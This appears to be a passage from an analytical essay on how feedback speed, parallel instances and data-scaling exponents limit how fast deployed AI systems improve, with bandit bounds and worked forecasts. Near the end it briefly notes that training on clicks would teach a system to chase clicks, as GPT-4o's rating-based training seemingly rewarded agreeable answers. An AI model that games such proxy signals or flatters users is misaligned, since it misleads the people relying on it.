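The AI Futures Project post from August considers delays similar to those in this calculation. Lifland expected that accounting for data shortages would lengthen the forecast somewhat. To allow for unknown sequential steps, Halstead set, in about a quarter of the simulations, a six-month minimum on the time between automated coding and AI that is better than top experts at nearly everything. The group also changed its model to include the training needed to apply each software improvement, which made very fast progress less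 likely.

### How many rounds it takes to choose from a fixed list

If the options already exist and the system only has to find the best one, it needs surprisingly few rounds. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, study a learner that makes T choices among K options but sees results only at the end of each of M rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that the smallest regret it can guarantee in the worst case is proportional to

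√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

With one round, the exponent is 1, so regret grows in proportion to the number of choices. The exponent falls to 2/3 with two rounds and 4/7 with three, and it quickly approaches 1/2, the exponent for a learner that updates after every choice. The table applies the formula to a billion choices.

| Rounds | Regret relative to updating after every choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 32,000 times |
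| 2 | 32 times |
| 3 | 4.4 times |
| 4 | 2 times |
| 5 | 1.4 times |

The method that achieves this is simple:

1. Try every remaining option equally often during a round.
2. At the end of the round, drop each option whose average falls short of the best average by more than chance would explain.
3. Repeat until the last round, then use the option with the best average.

The rounds have to grow quickly. With three rounds and a billion choices, the first round ends after about 139,000 choices, the second ends after about 52 million, and the third covers the rest. Gao and colleagues also show that setting each round's size along the way instead of in advance can hardly improve the guarantee.

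A stricter standard requires very low regret when the best option is clearly better than the others. Regret then grows with T^(1/M), which for a T of one billion is a factor of 1,000 with three rounds and 5.6 with twelve. As with batched Thompson sampling, a number of rounds proportional to log T, which is about 21 here, is enough to meet this standard. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves this for any number of options. *Batched bandit problems* (2015), which covers two options, notes that clinical trials often have far fewer rounds than that, so the limit on rounds matters for them.

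These results suggest that the number of serial rounds matters little when the options are known. Even a system that gets results only once a month has twelve rounds a year, which is enough to choose well from a fixed list if it has many users and the options themselves don't change.

But the theorems assume that all K options exist at the start. A learning system often creates its next option from the results of the last one. For example, a coding agent may have to learn to write good tests before it can learn to restructure code by relying on them. If so, no number of instances can try the second skill in the first round. A forecast should therefore count the rounds needed to create new options, which may be many more than the handful needed to choose among existing ones.

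### What studies of data suggest about the exponent

Retail forecasting gives some evidence on whether a longer history is worth more than a wider spread of data. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, examined how accurately Amazon could predict sales as it gained more products, N, and more time periods of data for each product, T. In theory, the error should shrink in proportion to

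1/√N + 1/√T.

Even this formula limits the benefit of adding products. With a million products and 100 weeks of history, the sum is 0.101. Ten times as many products would reduce it by less than 1%, while ten times as many weeks would reduce it by 68%. The advantage of longer histories was even clearer in the measured results. Forecasts improved as each product's history grew, but adding products had almost no effect.

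If products correspond to instances, this suggests a low exponent for N. But the comparison is loose, partly because predicting sales involves no exploration. A longer history also gives more data on the same product, so the result may show that a product's own past is more useful than other products' sales. That would support the earlier point about differences between users, but it would not show that learning needs many rounds.

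Evidence from reinforcement learning also weighs against large returns, though less directly. Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning needs roughly a million times as much computing to produce a gain similar to that from one generation of GPT models to the next. If the number of attempts grows in proportion to computing, that means a million times as many attempts. Ord derived the estimate from charts for OpenAI's o-series models, so it may not hold for newer methods.

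One reason for slow returns is that a verdict of success or failure contains little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the verdict contains on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A yes-or-no outcome provides, on average, at most one bit of information, when the probability of success is 50%, and 0.08 bits when it is 1%, however long the attempt took. A month-long project that ends in a yes or no therefore provides no more information than a single accepted edit. A written correction of a hundred words can contain several hundred bits, though many of them will be irrelevant. The type of feedback can matter as much as the number of users, as the experiments with corrections found.

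An operator can estimate the exponent directly instead of borrowing one from another field. This takes two copies of the model, one trained on a tenth of the feedback and the other on all of it. If the error falls from 20% to 15.9%, the exponent is 0.1, and if it falls to 6.3%, the exponent is 0.5. Both copies need the same number of training rounds, or the comparison will mix the effect of more data with the effect of more updating.

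### A procedure for making the forecast

The earlier results can be combined as follows:

1. Estimate the usable feedback per day. Multiply the number of tasks by the share whose outcome the system observes, and by the share of customers who allow training on their data.
2. Apply the discounts for correlated instances and for lessons that hold for only some users.
3. Set aside the errors that the system could correct only by trying excluded or high-stakes actions. They stay where they are unless evidence comes from a simulator, a person or another source.
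4. Count the serial rounds. Divide the forecast period by the time needed to see outcomes, train the model, test it and release it.
5. Choose a returns curve, and calculate the result with a low and a high exponent.

The last step uses

Future error = E_fixed + E_learnable × (D/D₀)^(−a),

where E_fixed is the error set aside in the third step, E_learnable is the rest, D₀ is the effective amount of data the system has learned from so far, and D is the amount it will have by the end.

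Only the ratio of D to D₀ matters, so a discount cancels out unless it grows with the number of instances. Suppose a system has five million outcomes a day, with a correlation of 0.00001 between any two. By the formula for effective sample size, they are equivalent to about 98,000 independent outcomes, and fifty million would be equivalent to about 99,800. Ten times as many instances would therefore give the operator only 2% more information, and even with an exponent of 0.5 the error would fall by less than 1%. Randomized comparisons avoid most of this loss, so the forecast also depends on how the operator assigns experiments.

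### Short coding edits

Suppose a coding agent makes ten million edits a day and fails on 20% of them. The operator can observe and train on the outcomes of half the edits, or five million. Each programmer receives 100 edits a day, and the outcomes for the same programmer have a correlation of 0.05. If the operator randomizes by programmer, the five million outcomes are equivalent to about 840,000 independent ones. If a fifth of the lessons apply only to the customer they came from, about 670,000 remain.

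At Composer's pace of one release every five hours, the operator has 4.8 rounds a day, or about 1,750 a year. Each round provides about 140,000 effective observations, and with an exploration rate of 1%, about 1,400 of these come from untried behaviour. With that many, the operator can detect a change of about 3 percentage points in the failure rate in one round. Detecting a change of 0.3 points would take a hundred rounds, or three weeks. Training can still adjust the model every five hours, but the operator often won't know from live trials whether a small adjustment helped.

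Suppose also that 1 of the 20 points of error comes from actions the agent never tries on live projects, and that the system has learned from 30 days of feedback. The table gives the failure rate after another year.

| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of instances | 15.7% | 6.2% |
| Ten times as many instances | 12.7% | 2.7% |

The exponent makes more difference than the number of instances. With an exponent of 0.5 and the present traffic, the agent would do far better than with an exponent of 0.1 and ten times the traffic. As the other errors disappear, the fixed error from actions the agent never tries makes up a larger share of the remaining failures, reaching more than a third in the best case.

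### Work judged after a month

Suppose an agent plans marketing campaigns, and clients need 30 days to find out whether a campaign made money. The operator gets about twelve rounds a year, whether there are a thousand instances or a billion. If training and testing add three days to each round, the number falls to eleven. AI that did the training and testing ten times as fast would bring it back to twelve but no higher, because clients would still need 30 days to get their results.

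If the agent only has to choose among 50 known types of campaign, twelve rounds are enough. Suppose instead that a much better strategy requires 50 improvements, each of which the system can find only by building on the one before, with 1,000 candidates at each step. A thousand campaigns can cover every candidate for one step. Covering every combination of two steps in the same round would take a million campaigns, and three steps would take a billion. Depth was hard to reach by chance in a single task for the same reason.

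| Trials per round | Steps per round | Time with monthly results | Time with a five-hour cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 months | 10 days |
| 1 million | 2 | 25 months | 5 days |
| 1 billion | 3 | 17 months | 3.5 days |

The table assumes that one trial is enough to recognise a success, which favours parallel deployment. Even so, the second thousandfold increase in instances saves only eight months. The number of instances affects the number of steps per round only through its logarithm, while shortening the rounds reduces the total time proportionally.

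Better judgement can reduce the number of rounds much more than extra instances can. If the model could narrow the candidates from 1,000 to 10 at each step, a thousand campaigns would cover three steps per round, as many as a billion would without that knowledge. A billion would cover nine, and the whole sequence would take about six months. A more capable model therefore needs fewer rounds, which is the strongest reason to doubt forecasts that treat slow feedback as a fixed barrier. However, if the model's judgement improves only through earlier campaigns, the improvement has to wait for their results.

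The operator could also use an early signal, such as clicks after one day, to run up to thirty times as many rounds. This works if clicks predict profits. If they don't, the system will quickly learn to produce clicks, much as GPT-4o's training on users' ratings seems to have rewarded agreeable answers.

By the same calculation, the pressure to release early that Patel describes would be strongest where results arrive quickly. A company that delays release by four months loses about 580 rounds if each takes five hours, but only four if each takes a month. If errors follow a power law in the amount of data, a company with 20 months of data instead of 24 makes about 2% more errors with an exponent of 0.1 and 10% more with an exponent of 0.5. A company that holds back a coding model can replace some of the lost rounds by using the model internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It has no such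 substitute for customers' marketing campaigns, but it also loses fewer rounds there by waiting.
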